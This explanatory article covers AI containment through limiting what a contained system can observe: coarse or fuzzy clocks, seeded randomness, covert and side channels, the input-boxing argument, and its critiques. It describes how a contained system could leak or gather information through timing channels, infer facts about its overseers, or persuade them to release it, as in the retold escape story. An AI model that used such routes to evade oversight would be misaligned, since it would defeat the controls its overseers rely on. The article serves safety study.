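# Limiting what a contained AI system can measure: clocks, randomness and environment details as safety controls

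## What it means to limit what a contained system can observe

Containment, in AI safety, means running an AI system so that it can affect and learn about the outside world only through channels its overseers chose. The overseers are the people and tools that run the system, watch it and can stop it. Most writing on containment covers what gets out of the system, but a smaller body of work covers what gets in, particularly how finely the system can measure the machine it runs on and the world around it. Overseers might limit these measurements by giving the system a coarse clock or none, random numbers that they can reproduce, and few details about its surroundings.

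Suppose a company gives an AI agent a programming task on a sealed machine with no network connection. The agent is a language model working in a loop. It writes code, the machine runs the code, and the results come back to the model as text. Only a folder of finished work leaves the machine. The overseers still have to decide what the agent's code may read on the machine itself, and the clock is difficult to decide about. They could keep the ordinary system clock, which on a modern computer counts in nanoseconds (billionths of a second), substitute one that moves only once every 20 milliseconds, or provide no clock at all.

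Programmers use the nanosecond clock for legitimate work, such as checking whether a change made a program faster, but it can also expose information about other programs. A processor keeps recently used data in a small memory called the cache, which is much faster to read than main memory. Programs on one processor often share parts of the cache, so one program's activity changes how long another's reads take. According to IEEE's *Side-channel Attacks*, an overview of the field, cache timing can leak information between processes and even between virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud providers use to keep customers apart. A program on the sealed machine could therefore learn something about other programs on the same processor if it can time its own reads finely enough. With the 20-millisecond clock, it could rarely tell a fast read from a slow one.

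### Channels, intended and unintended

An input channel is any path by which outside information reaches the contained system, and an output channel is any path by which information leaves it. In the example, the overseers chose the task description as an input and the folder of finished work as an output, but the difficulty comes from paths that nobody chose.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described this difficulty for ordinary software, decades before anyone applied it to AI. A customer gives confidential data to a service, meaning a program that somebody else wrote, and worries that it will pass the data to the service's owner. Such a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a service that computes wrong answers at least leaves the customer with those answers as evidence. Lampson called the task of constraining a program so that it cannot leak the "confinement problem".

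Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as the service writing the data to a file or sending its owner a message. Less obviously, the service can encode data in its bill, because the owner has to receive a copy. It can also vary how much it computes and how much it uses the disk, so that another program running at the same time can detect the whole system speeding up and slowing down. Lampson sorted the leaks into storage channels, such as the files; legitimate channels, such as the bill; and covert channels, which he defined as "not intended for information transfer at all".

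Total isolation would stop all of this, but Lampson judged it impractical because any running program depends on the operating system, whose own services can leak. He proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the confined program feeds into the legitimate and covert channels. The operating system enforces the choice, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. He expected enforcement to take substantial resources. A less demanding option, for a customer who could tolerate some leakage, was to cap how much the covert channels could carry, which is the kind of limit a coarse clock provides. For example, a suitably restricted form of bill cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", while eliminating it takes far more drastic measures.

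Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999), noted that security researchers had since come to count storage channels as well as timing channels as covert channels, and to treat misuse of legitimate channels as a separate subject, information hiding. He describes a covert channel as a way for two processes that lack permission to communicate to do so anyway, a few bits at a time, by affecting resources they share. Millen learned of such channels just after he finished a mathematical proof that an experimental operating-system kernel satisfied a standard formal model of secrecy. The kernel's designer then explained that a high-security process could signal to a low-security one by using up the disk quota. The proof was correct but missed this channel because the model did not include the disk quota.

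Information leaks through a side channel without anyone trying to send it, whereas a covert channel has a deliberate sender. In the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the *side channel* entry describes an attacker who infers a secret from a program's execution time or memory use, or from physical effects such as power consumption. The *covert channel* entry requires "two cooperating entities" who transfer information against the system's security policy. A program that times its cache reads to learn about a neighbouring program is using a side channel. If the neighbour were varying its cache use on purpose to pass a message, the same physical effect would be a covert channel.

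Both kinds are hard to eliminate because they come from sharing resources. An engineer recalling his work on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, explains that if one process might have to wait depending on what another does, the observable wait creates a timing channel between them. Closing the channel that processor demand creates would have meant assigning fixed time slots in advance and leaving the processor idle whenever a high-security process did not use its slot.

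A contained AI system could be either the observer or the sender in a covert channel. Restricting its clock helps mainly when it is the observer, because a coarser clock makes its measurements worse. If it is the sender, an outside observer watching the machine's load can use its own clock. Steven Lipner raised a version of this problem in a 1975 reply to Lampson. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner considered giving each program a virtual time that depended only on its own activity, but doubted that this could work because users also have a sense of time from outside the system. Some covert channels don't need a clock at all. In one of Lampson's examples, two programs communicate through whether certain files are open, and they keep in step by acknowledging each bit.

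### The model, its programs and its training

A limit on resolution (the smallest difference in a quantity that an observer can reliably detect) affects a model, the programs it launches and the knowledge it acquired in training very differently. Discussions of what an AI system can observe often conflate these three, but they need to be considered separately.

A language model receives its instructions, the user's messages and the results of its tools as text. It cannot directly read the processor's clock. During a run, it can tell the date only if the date appears in that text or if it guesses from what it learned earlier.

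A program that the model launches can read the system clock a million times, look up the processor type and the amount of free memory, do statistics on the results and print a single line. The model receives only that line, but the program took its measurements at the full resolution of the machine. A coarse clock directly limits what the program can measure. It also indirectly limits what the model can find out, since the program can't report a difference that it couldn't measure.

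Information in text can bypass the restriction even when no one intends it to. A log file with exact timestamps, copied into the container as part of the task, gives the model precise times even if the system clock is coarse. Overseers who want to limit what the model learns about time have to treat text as a separate input channel.

Limiting what a system can observe does not change its prior knowledge, meaning what it already knows when a run begins. A model that has read processor manuals still knows what they say about how caches behave when it runs under a 20-millisecond clock. But it cannot learn from training what state its particular machine is in at a given moment, and a limit on resolution can withhold that information.

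### What overseers can restrict, and how

The proposals concern three kinds of observation: time, randomness and environment details. Time includes any counter that advances steadily, since a program can use one as a clock. Randomness counts as an observation because a machine typically derives truly random numbers from physical unpredictability, so a program that requests one receives information that the overseers did not choose and cannot reproduce. Environment details are facts that identify where the system is running, such as the processor model, the machine's name or the number of other users.

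Overseers can restrict a quantity in three ways. They can remove it, for example by replacing the machine's source of true randomness with a generator whose output depends only on a starting number, the seed, that they hold. They can coarsen it by rounding, as with the 20-millisecond clock or a memory size reported only to the nearest 64 gigabytes. Or they can add noise, which is random error introduced on purpose. Millen describes one example, "fuzzy time", in which the system misstates the time slightly and at random.

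Not every operation suits every target. Rounding a random number or adding noise to it leaves it unpredictable, so for randomness the practical choice is whether to replace the source. Adding a small random error to a machine's name makes no sense, but overseers can withhold the name or replace it with a generic one.

### Measuring an observation in bits

To compare these operations, overseers need a measure of how much an observation reveals. Shannon supplied one in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). An observation that can take N equally likely values carries log₂ N bits. A switch with two positions stores one bit, and ten such switches store ten bits because together they have 2¹⁰ possible states.

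If a clock's reading can have 1,024 values, all equally likely from the point of view of the program about to read it, the reading carries 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. If the overseers round the reading so that only 8 values remain, each covering a block of 128 of the old ones, it carries 3 bits, since 8 is 2³, and the rounding has removed 7 bits.

When the values are not equally likely, the count has to allow for how predictable they are. Shannon's measure for this is entropy:

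H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th value. Shannon's example is a source that produces four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 bits if all four were equally likely. The probabilities describe what the observer expects, so the entropy depends on what the observer already knows. A program that already knows which of the 8 blocks the time falls in gains nothing from the rounded clock, but would still gain 7 bits from the original clock.

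What overseers mostly care about is how much a reading reveals about something else. Shannon's answer was to take the uncertainty about the hidden quantity X before the observation and subtract the uncertainty that remains after seeing the observation Y. Later writers call the result mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

For the rounded clock, X is the exact time, with 10 bits of uncertainty, and Y is the rounded reading. After the reading, 128 equally likely times remain, which is 7 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 10 − 7 = 3 bits, as before.

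The same formula applies to noisy channels. Shannon imagined a line carrying 1,000 binary digits per second, with zeros and ones equally likely and one digit in a hundred arriving wrong. The receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and this uncertainty reduces the information received by 81 bits per second, to 919. Counting the correct digits would give 990, which is too high. If half the digits arrive wrong, the receiver learns nothing from them, even though 500 per second are still right by chance.

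Shannon also separated noise from distortion, in which a given input always produces the same output. A receiver can undo a distortion if it is reversible. For example, if a clock is always exactly one hour fast, a program that learns of the offset can subtract it. Rounding is an irreversible distortion, since 128 different times produce the same reading. So a coarse clock restricts a program differently from a wrong one, even if the wrong clock looks less accurate.

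Suppose a read on the sealed machine takes 40 nanoseconds if a neighbouring program has recently been active and 90 if it has not, and the two cases are equally likely (the durations are invented for illustration). A nanosecond clock can distinguish the two cases, so one timed read yields one full bit about the neighbour. If the clock advances only every 20 milliseconds, the probability that it advances during a read starting at a random moment is 2 in a million in the first case and 4.5 in a million in the second. The mutual information is then less than a millionth of a bit. It is still above zero, and Lampson had already warned that suitable encoding can send information reliably through any effect, however small, though the rate would be very low.

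A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Shannon defined it as the maximum of the mutual information over all the ways a sender might use the channel, and proved that a sender can transmit at any rate below capacity with as few errors as desired, but at no rate above it. Noise that leaves the capacity above zero therefore slows a covert channel without closing it. Capacity is the right measure for covert channels because overseers have to assume that the sender and receiver picked a good code. For a side channel it is a worst case, since the program leaks information unintentionally. *SC-31*, a control in NIST's catalogue of security controls reproduced by CSF Tools, calls for organisations to look for possible covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth.

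### The leakproof singularity

The philosopher David Chalmers strongly influenced the argument that AI containment must also restrict what information reaches the system. The blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009) lists the advice he gave in a talk that year for keeping a rapidly improving AI under control: create it in a simulated world, allow "no red pills" (in the film *The Matrix*, the red pill lets a person leave the simulation), give it no external input, and go slow.

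When Chalmers published the argument in 2010, the rule about input had softened to "minimize input". He argued that a simulated world that let no information out would be pointless, because its makers could not observe it. But the makers can also give the systems inside access to the real world, and a superintelligent system that could talk to them would persuade them to do so. Even if they only watched, a system that had read human texts could model their psychology and behave in whatever way would get it released. Chalmers concluded that the makers must stop information from leaking in as well as out. They cannot keep all of it from getting in, because they designed the simulated world and a clever enough inhabitant could infer things about them from the design. He therefore advised them to minimize quirks of design and any hint that the world had a designer.

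Chalmers thought even this would almost certainly fail with a superintelligence, and he called the leakproof singularity an unattainable ideal, though one still worth approximating. With early systems, at or somewhat above human level, avoiding red pills and communication could let people observe the systems for a period without giving them control over anything. He judged this almost certainly safer than building AI in physical bodies.

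Chalmers was worried about a contained system's knowledge of human beings. Today's language models fail his condition before containment begins because they are trained largely on human text, and a coarse clock does not change that. The narrower advice to withhold facts about the container and the current run still applies, as does the expectation that some of those facts will reach the system anyway.

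Later work brought the idea closer to computer security. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) recast Chalmers's proposal as the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem", borrowing Lampson's term, and offered a protocol that he said "might delay" harm from superintelligence. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) starts from the needs of research teams who must test a powerful system before they use it. One of its requirements for a container is that randomness come only from an explicit seed. Other writers have since called restricting what a system can learn "input boxing".

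## Whether less information means less power to act

Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, an AI safety research group, argue that input boxing could contain an AI system of any intelligence by limiting how much information it has. If they are right, overseers could rely on a count of the bits of information the system has, without needing to outthink it or foresee its plans. The argument draws on control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how a device such as a thermostat or an autopilot keeps something in a desired state.

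### The input-boxing argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Bringing about a particular outcome in the world takes information about the world.
2. A system gets this information only from its initial conditions, chiefly its training, and from its sensors. Reasoning can draw out what these sources contain but cannot add to it.
3. Any given escape takes some minimum amount of information, which depends on the system's surroundings and not on its abilities.
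4. Overseers can keep the system's information below that minimum.

It follows that the system cannot escape, however intelligent it is.

Shovelain and Mckernon deliberately assume the worst about intelligence. Their imagined system draws every conclusion that its information supports, so making it cleverer changes nothing. They write I_T for the information it has at time T and I_X for the information that an action X requires. If X is the easiest possible escape, the system is input boxed as long as

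I_T < I_X

In their accounting, I_T starts at what the system initially knew, rises as its sensors add information and falls as the system uses information up. Subtracting used information makes sense for facts that go out of date, such as the position of a moving object. But a system doesn't lose its knowledge of a building's layout by using it, and it can accumulate facts like that for as long as it runs.

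They admit that limiting the sensors is hard in practice. Even a single low-resolution camera might pick up stray magnetic fields or vibrations from nearby voices, and a capable enough system could interpret them.

Another problem is that the inequality compares total amounts of information, regardless of what the information is about. A million bits about the weather would not help a system open a safe. Shovelain and Mckernon recognise this and consider withholding only the information that matters for dangerous actions. This would make the system more useful, but they accept that it would remove the guarantee. They also mention delaying everything the system learns by, for example, 24 hours, which would hamper it most in fast-moving activities such as trading shares.

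To support the first premise, they cite the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970. A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity where it should be. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes the original set-up, in which the regulator receives an input from a system and responds with an action, and the action and the system together produce an output. According to the theorem, a regulator can regulate well only if it amounts to a model of whatever it regulates.

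The theorem supports the premise less than this conclusion suggests. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), mathematicians have proved it only in limited settings. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. The paper does prove a reworked version of the theorem, but that version concerns how an observer can interpret an agent that regulates something, so overseers can't use it to calculate how many bits to withhold. The original theorem also describes the best possible regulators, and a system need not be one to escape, because it has to succeed only once.

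### What a bit of observation can buy

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit that does come in bits. They measured control by entropy, the measure of uncertainty from the previous section. If a controller reliably brings a system to one state, nobody is uncertain about where the system will end up, so successful control lowers the system's entropy. They then compared two kinds of controller. An open-loop controller acts blindly, like a heater on a timer, while a closed-loop controller acts on a measurement, like a thermostat. Their theorem is

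ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_closed is the entropy the measuring controller removes, ΔH_open is the most entropy blind control can remove, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's setting C. Each bit the controller gathers about the state therefore lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than blind control can.

Their simplest example amounts to a switch that is equally likely to be up or down, and a controller that can flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller can't reduce the uncertainty about the switch's position, because a random switch is still random after a flip. If the controller sees the switch first, it can flip it only when it is down, so the switch always ends up in the up position and the full bit of uncertainty is removed.

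Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), extended the analysis to imperfect sensors. If the sensor misreads the switch 11% of the time, the reading carries about half a bit, and the controller removes about half a bit of uncertainty. They also analysed a sensor with limited resolution. Suppose an object lies somewhere on a one-metre track and the sensor reports only which of eight 12.5-centimetre sections it is in. The reading carries 3 bits, and the controller can bring the object to within a 12.5-centimetre range around its target. If the sections are 50 centimetres long, the reading carries only 1 bit and the range grows to 50 centimetres, doubling for each bit lost.

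When a sensor is noisy, a controller that accounts for the noise loses only the information the noise destroys. For example, if the sensor's random error is as large as the spread of positions it is measuring, and both follow a bell curve, a controller that moves the object the full indicated distance achieves nothing, because it replaces one uncertainty with another of the same size. If it moves the object only half that distance, it removes half a bit of uncertainty, which is all the information the reading contained about the position.

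These results support the idea that poorer measurement means poorer control, but they limit precision much more than they limit damage. Touchette and Lloyd point out that some actions need no information because they lead to the same result from many starting points. A button that sets the switch to "up" works whether or not anyone has looked at the switch, and erasing a disk is similar. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, also found a case in which a controller with no information could optimally spread a system's states more widely than they would spread on their own.

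Entropy also doesn't depend on which outcome occurs. A door certain to be locked and a door certain to be open both have zero entropy, but only one of these outcomes is good for the overseers. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient.

### Keeping an unstable system steady

The data-rate theorem concerns systems that drift further and further from where they should be unless someone corrects them. A pole balanced on a fingertip is one example, since a small lean quickly becomes a larger one. In the simplest model, the deviation x changes at each step according to

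x_{t+1} = λx_t + u_t

where λ is the growth factor and u_t is the controller's correction. Engineers call this system linear because the next deviation is just a multiple of the current one plus the correction. If λ is greater than 1, stabilising the system takes an information rate R, in bits per step, of

R > log₂ λ

This is because uncertainty grows along with the deviation. Suppose λ = 2 and the controller knows the pole's position to within an 8-millimetre range. One step later, that range has grown to 16 millimetres. With one bit, the controller can learn which half of the range the pole is in, which brings the uncertainty back to 8 millimetres. At exactly 1 bit per step the uncertainty stays constant, with more it shrinks, and with less it grows without limit.

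If λ = 1.1, the threshold is log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14 bits per step. The range grows by 10% per step and takes a little over seven steps to double, so one bit every seven steps is enough, but one every eight is too few. Controlling a slightly unstable system therefore takes very little information. For a system with several directions of growth, the threshold is the sum of the logarithms of their growth factors.

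The classical theorem assumes that the system is measured perfectly and that only the link carrying the measurements to the controller limits information. A coarse clock limits information earlier, in the measurement itself. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that essentially the same threshold applies in this case. Below the threshold, no method of estimation or control can keep the average squared error from growing without bound, even with a complicated, nonlinear sensor. Success may still require an extra margin above the threshold, depending on the kind of uncertainty the measurements leave. The impossibility result matters most for containment because it applies to every possible controller, including a superintelligent one.

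A linear system is a fair model of anything that has to be corrected indefinitely and whose errors grow by a roughly constant factor. It can also approximate small deviations in a more complicated system. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that the smallest data rate for holding a nonlinear system at an equilibrium is determined by its linear approximation there. But it stresses that staying near one point, staying within a region and stabilising from any starting point are fundamentally different problems for nonlinear systems. In a linear system, similar methods handle all three.

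The theorem gives no useful bound for a system that is already stable. A more general bound from Leighton and colleagues fills part of this gap. It requires the controller to receive information at least as fast as the system's entropy would rise if control stopped. For a switch that keeps flipping at random, their formula gives a minimum of 0.49 bits per average interval between flips to keep it in the right position 70% of the time, and about 6.5 bits to keep it there 99% of the time. Here too, more precise control requires more information. Less precise behaviour can require very little, and they cite an estimate that bacteria find their way towards food using roughly a hundredth of a bit per second.

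An escape would probably be a one-off change to surroundings that mostly hold still, which is quite unlike balancing a pole. A file stays where it is until something moves it, so its growth factor is 1, and log₂ 1 is zero. A slow supply of information may only delay the system there. Leighton and colleagues leave one-off moves from one state to another for future work, so even their more general bound doesn't cover the case that matters most for input boxing.

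### A password worth a million bits

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem does not establish a general rule that one bit of observation adds at most one bit of influence. John Wentworth, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, conjectured a similar rule but later concluded that it was false. He had proposed that observing N additional bits lets a system perform at most N additional bits of optimisation, where optimisation means steering an outcome towards a chosen goal.

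The counterexample is a channel that can carry a million-bit message but delivers it only if the sender includes the correct password of 50 random bits. A sender who doesn't know the password has one chance in 2⁵⁰ of guessing it, so on average about a billionth of a bit gets through. A sender who has observed those 50 bits can deliver all million bits of the message.

Despite the apparent conflict, this is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem because their 2004 paper defines the blind baseline as the most entropy that blind control could remove from *any* starting distribution, including easier ones than the controller actually faces. If the message overwrites a million bits of random memory, one possible starting distribution has the password fixed at a string that the blind controller happens to use. From there, the controller can set all million bits without observing anything,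 so the baseline is already a million bits. The theorem holds, but it hardly restricts a system that might learn a password. If the baseline were what blind control could achieve in the actual situation, the one-for-one rule would be false.

Shovelain and Mckernon reply that a password is useful only because it lets the system gather or unlock more information, which input boxing also restricts. The reply works if the password opens an archive, because the system would still have to read the archive. But in Wentworth's example, the sender learns nothing after the password. It sends the million bits outwards and supplies their content itself. Overseers could block them by restricting the output channel, but then the limit on output would be containing the system.

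Still, the same example shows where withholding information works best. A system that has not seen the password has about one chance in a quadrillion of guessing it on a single attempt, and greater intelligence would not improve those odds. The channel is protected because the system lacks 50 particular bits. Knowing everything else about the channel, and billions of bits about other things, would not help the system guess them. An overseer who limited the total information the system received but let those 50 bits through would have achieved much less.

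### What the system already knows

Shovelain and Mckernon also say in their reply that the immediate value of a password cannot exceed the information in the password plus the system's prior knowledge. For a language model, prior knowledge is by far the larger of the two. A model trained on web text starts its run with a great deal of information about how operating systems work, how people behave and how engineers typically configure machines.

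In the inequality, what the system learned in training counts towards I_T before the overseers have shown it anything. Suppose, for illustration, that an escape takes 1,000,050 bits and training has already supplied a million. The overseers then have to keep everything the system learns during the run below 50 bits, which is less than seven characters of ordinary text (56 bits). The real margin could be much larger or much smaller. Shovelain and Mckernon offer no way to measure how much information an escape takes or how much training has supplied. Overseers would need to know both quite accurately, because a limit on sensors can only restrict what the system learns during the run, and that has to stay below the difference between the two.

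This objection shows that present-day language models don't meet the fourth premise, but the argument's logic still holds, since Shovelain and Mckernon explicitly list initial conditions among the things to restrict. Overseers could in principle train a model on much less data. However, Shovelain and Mckernon note that powerful AI systems rely on vast amounts of data and that restricting it would restrict what they can do, so a model ignorant enough to be input boxed in their sense might be too limited to be worth boxing.

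Prior knowledge also makes each new bit more valuable. If a model has narrowed its surroundings down to 1,024 equally likely possibilities, ten bits are enough to identify the real one. The model can then use all its prior knowledge about that case.

Shovelain and Mckernon suggest distinguishing information about laws from information about environments. Laws are regularities that hold in many places, such as the rules of chemistry. Training supplies most of the important ones because people have written them down, but it cannot supply a random key that a machine generated this morning. Input boxing is much more plausible as a way to withhold such current, unpredictable facts than as a cap on everything a system knows.

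### How much a few frames can reveal

Withholding a fact from a system may not be enough if the system can infer it from something else. Writers on AI disagree sharply about how much a very intelligent system could infer from very little data, and one long-running version of the dispute concerns a falling apple.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), people on Earth see stars change brightness, one per second, and realise that the changes encode data. The first 4,194,304 bits form a single picture, and the next picture comes ten years later. With that much time to think about each picture, they work out the physics of the world it shows. They conclude that they live in a simulation and that its makers are not very intelligent. They trick the makers into giving them internet access and build machines in the makers' world. The makers never suspect anything, because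 their thinkers have assured them that there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from sensory data.

Yudkowsky agrees that there is a bound, since each additional bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability spread across hypotheses. But four million bits allow many halvings, and he argues that human scientists use their data far less efficiently than this. He complains that people take "bounded" to mean small, although the power output of a supernova is also bounded. As an illustration, he says that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would, by the third frame, have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a serious hypothesis, though perhaps not the leading one.

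*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, challenges this. The physicist takes the claim to be about evidence, since anyone can write down an equation without having grounds to believe it. The physicist grants that a blank mind would learn a lot from the first few frames, and might work out that objects exist, that space has three dimensions and that the apple is accelerating. After that, new frames quickly become less informative, because frame 21 mostly repeats the first 20. Extra pixels don't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel camera reveals hardly more than a Game Boy camera when the room is dark and the lens cap is on.

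The deeper problem is that the webcam doesn't record the relevant differences. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, including two apples. But for two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is a few trillionths of a newton. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on it, an apple would move about a nanometre, far less than the width of a pixel. (The essay gives a tenth of that distance because it doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass, but this does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple's gravity pulls on it. More footage might not solve this, because the apples change the airflow around them, which might systematically push them together. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects on Earth, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

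The frames also fit many rival hypotheses. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. To prefer Newton's explanation, the system would have to assume an enormous mass out of frame, and nothing in three frames would favour general relativity over Newton. The physicist then reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer-generated, and that neither theory of gravity was used to make them.

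Some readers defended parts of Yudkowsky's claim in the comments. One argued that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind fluent in the mathematics, so such a mind would not need special evidence to consider it. Another guessed that the laws of physics would fit in less than a kilobyte, whereas images can supply megabytes. But a third pointed out that a hypothesis has to explain the image as well as the laws, so it must also describe a camera, a planet and apples, which takes far more bits than describing the laws.

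Yudkowsky's story makes a good case against assuming that a seemingly small amount of data is safe, because how much a person could infer from it is a poor guide to how much a better reasoner could. The apple example is weaker. A superintelligence might well think of general relativity after three frames, but with almost no evidence for the theory, it would have little to act on. The physicist shows convincingly that intelligence cannot recover a difference that the sensor never recorded, and this is the best argument in the dispute for limiting resolution. But the essay concedes that no real advanced AI would be limited to two frames and no other knowledge.

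A language model doesn't need the apple to learn physics, because it was trained on physics textbooks. For such a model, the physicist's argument applies instead to facts that training could not supply, such as whether a neighbouring program has just used the cache. A sufficiently coarse clock can hide that fact in any single measurement, but a program can repeat the measurement thousands of times, and averaging the results tends to cancel out purely random errors. More footage of the apples might not have helped in this way, because the wind's effect might not have been random. Whether repetition defeats a coarse or noisy clock therefore depends on what kind of error the overseers introduce.

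## Coarse and noisy clocks

Security researchers have tried coarse and noisy clocks since the early 1990s, mostly to stop one program from spying on or signalling to another on the same machine. Their results are the closest thing there is to evidence on whether a degraded clock would help contain an AI system.

### Why a timing channel needs two clocks

A program can detect that something took longer than usual only if it has something to compare it with. *The Last Mile* (Cock, Ge and colleagues, 2014) treats any stream of events as a clock. In its terms, a timing channel exists whenever the receiver has two clocks and the sender controls how fast one runs relative to the other.

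The standard example in the early research was the shared bus, the wiring that connects several processors to one memory. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* describes how a hostile program with access to secrets could pass them to a program on another processor. To send a 1, it floods the bus with requests for a millisecond, and to send a 0, it makes none. The receiver makes requests constantly and counts how many the memory completes each millisecond, reading a low count as a 1. This channel could carry more than 1,000 bits per second. The receiver relies on two clocks, its own completed requests and the millisecond timer. Without the timer, it could still count its requests but could not tell whether they were slow.

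Cock and colleagues accordingly group defences by whether they leave the receiver with a single clock, stop the sender from influencing the receiver's clocks, or add noise to those clocks. Leaving a single clock is hard because a program can always observe its own progress through its instructions, which already counts as a clock. Defenders would have to tie every other event the program can see to that progress, as systems with fully deterministic time do.

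### When two events look the same

Vasilikos, Nielson and colleagues, in *Timing Leaks and Coarse-Grained Clocks*, define a clock of period g as a counter that, at the true time t, shows

c(t) = ⌊t/g⌋ · g

The half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If g is 20 milliseconds, the clock shows 40 from the 40th millisecond until just before the 60th. Two events at times t₁ and t₂ are indistinguishable when c(t₁) = c(t₂), that is, when the clock does not advance between them. Events at 41 and 59 milliseconds appear simultaneous. Events at 59 and 61 milliseconds appear 20 milliseconds apart, although the actual gap is 2 milliseconds.

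A coarser clock can sometimes reveal more than a finer one, because so much depends on where the ticks fall. Suppose a program finishes after either 2 or 3 units of time, depending on a secret. A clock of period 2 shows 2 in both cases, so it reveals nothing. A clock of period 3 shows 0 in one case and 3 in the other, revealing the secret. Vasilikos and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the coarser clock's period is a multiple of the finer clock's and the secret fully determines the program's timing. Every tick of the coarser clock then coincides with a tick of the finer one, so the coarser clock can't separate two events that the finer clock doesn't. Going from one nanosecond to 20 milliseconds meets the condition on the period, but going from 20 milliseconds to 30 does not.

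Another weakness of regular rounding is that the ticks themselves are exact. Whenever a 20-millisecond clock advances, the true time is a precise multiple of 20 milliseconds, so a program can learn the exact time by waiting for a tick. If the gaps between ticks vary randomly, a program that sees a tick learns only roughly how much time has passed since the last one. Kohlbrenner and Shacham, in *Trusted Browsers for Uncertain Times*, concluded that rounding clocks "doesn't work" in web browsers and turned to random ticks instead.

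### Fuzzy time

Wei-Ming Hu of Digital Equipment Corporation introduced the idea of random ticks in 1991 under the name "fuzzy time". Fuzzy time is a set of techniques that slow covert timing channels by making every clock available to a program noisy (Hu, 1992). Digital built it into the VAX security kernel, software that ran several virtual machines on one computer and was designed to earn A1, the highest US government security rating of the time.

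A program can use any regular event as a clock, so blurring the system clock alone would not have been enough. The kernel intercepted all the events that might serve as clocks, including timer signals, notices that a disk or terminal had finished an operation, and data arriving directly in memory from a device. It held them back and released them together at the next tick of a fuzzy clock. It delayed the program's outgoing requests in the same way. Hu called the ticks for incoming events "upticks" and those for outgoing events "downticks". The gap between ticks varied at random from 1 to 19 milliseconds, and upticks came 20 milliseconds apart on average. A program could still read the time of day, but the kernel updated it only at ticks and rounded it to the nearest tenth of a second.

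This cut the bus channel from 1,000 signals per second to about 50. A sender could try to compensate by using more kinds of signal, such as four levels of bus traffic instead of two, but the bits carried per signal grow only with the logarithm of the number of levels. To get back to 1,000 bits per second, each of the 50 signals would have to carry 20 bits, which takes about a million distinguishable levels of traffic. Hu found that the randomness made most such schemes impractical. Each processor also had its own fuzzy clock, so the sender didn't know when the receiver's clock ticked and couldn't time its signals to match.

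Hu reported that the channel now carried less than ten bits per second. Gray asked how he got this figure and learned that Hu's team had written a sender and a receiver and measured how fast they communicated. Gray considered this a useful test but pointed out that it sets only a lower limit on the channel's capacity, since a better pair of programs might communicate faster. He tried to calculate the capacity itself and found the problem intractable, because a sender that chooses between two levels of traffic every millisecond has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns in a tenth of a second.

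Trostle (1993) analysed a mathematical model of a fuzzy-time system and still predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second, with upticks 20 milliseconds apart on average, as in the VAX kernel. That is about one bit per uptick, enough to leak a 1,024-bit encryption key in around 20 seconds. Trostle's figure and the one from Hu's team may not describe the same channel. Hu's team timed one pair of programs on real hardware, whereas Trostle worked from a model, and his remedies included redesigning the scheduler, which decides which program runs next. Trostle's figure is still safer for planning, because a slow result from one pair of programs can't rule out a faster pair. Whether 50 bits per second is acceptable depends on how much sensitive data the system could leak.

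Gray (1993), in *On analyzing the bus-contention channel under fuzzy time*, showed that calculating the channel's capacity becomes manageable under weaker assumptions about the setting in which the programs communicate. The result is at least as high as the capacity under the stronger assumptions, so it is an upper limit for those cases too.

Gray thought fuzzy time was an excellent idea, but he listed disadvantages that Hu had mostly left out. Fuzzy time is unsuitable for software that controls equipment in real time. Digital's benchmarks showed a loss of 5–6% in processor use, but nobody had published the effect of the delays on response times, which could be much worse in a program that uses the disk a lot. Fuzzy time also used more than 1,400 random bits per second, and the designers had accepted a lower-quality random number generator to produce them fast enough. If hostile programs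 could predict the ticks, or reconstruct them afterwards, much of the protection would be lost.

### Cycle counters and browser timers

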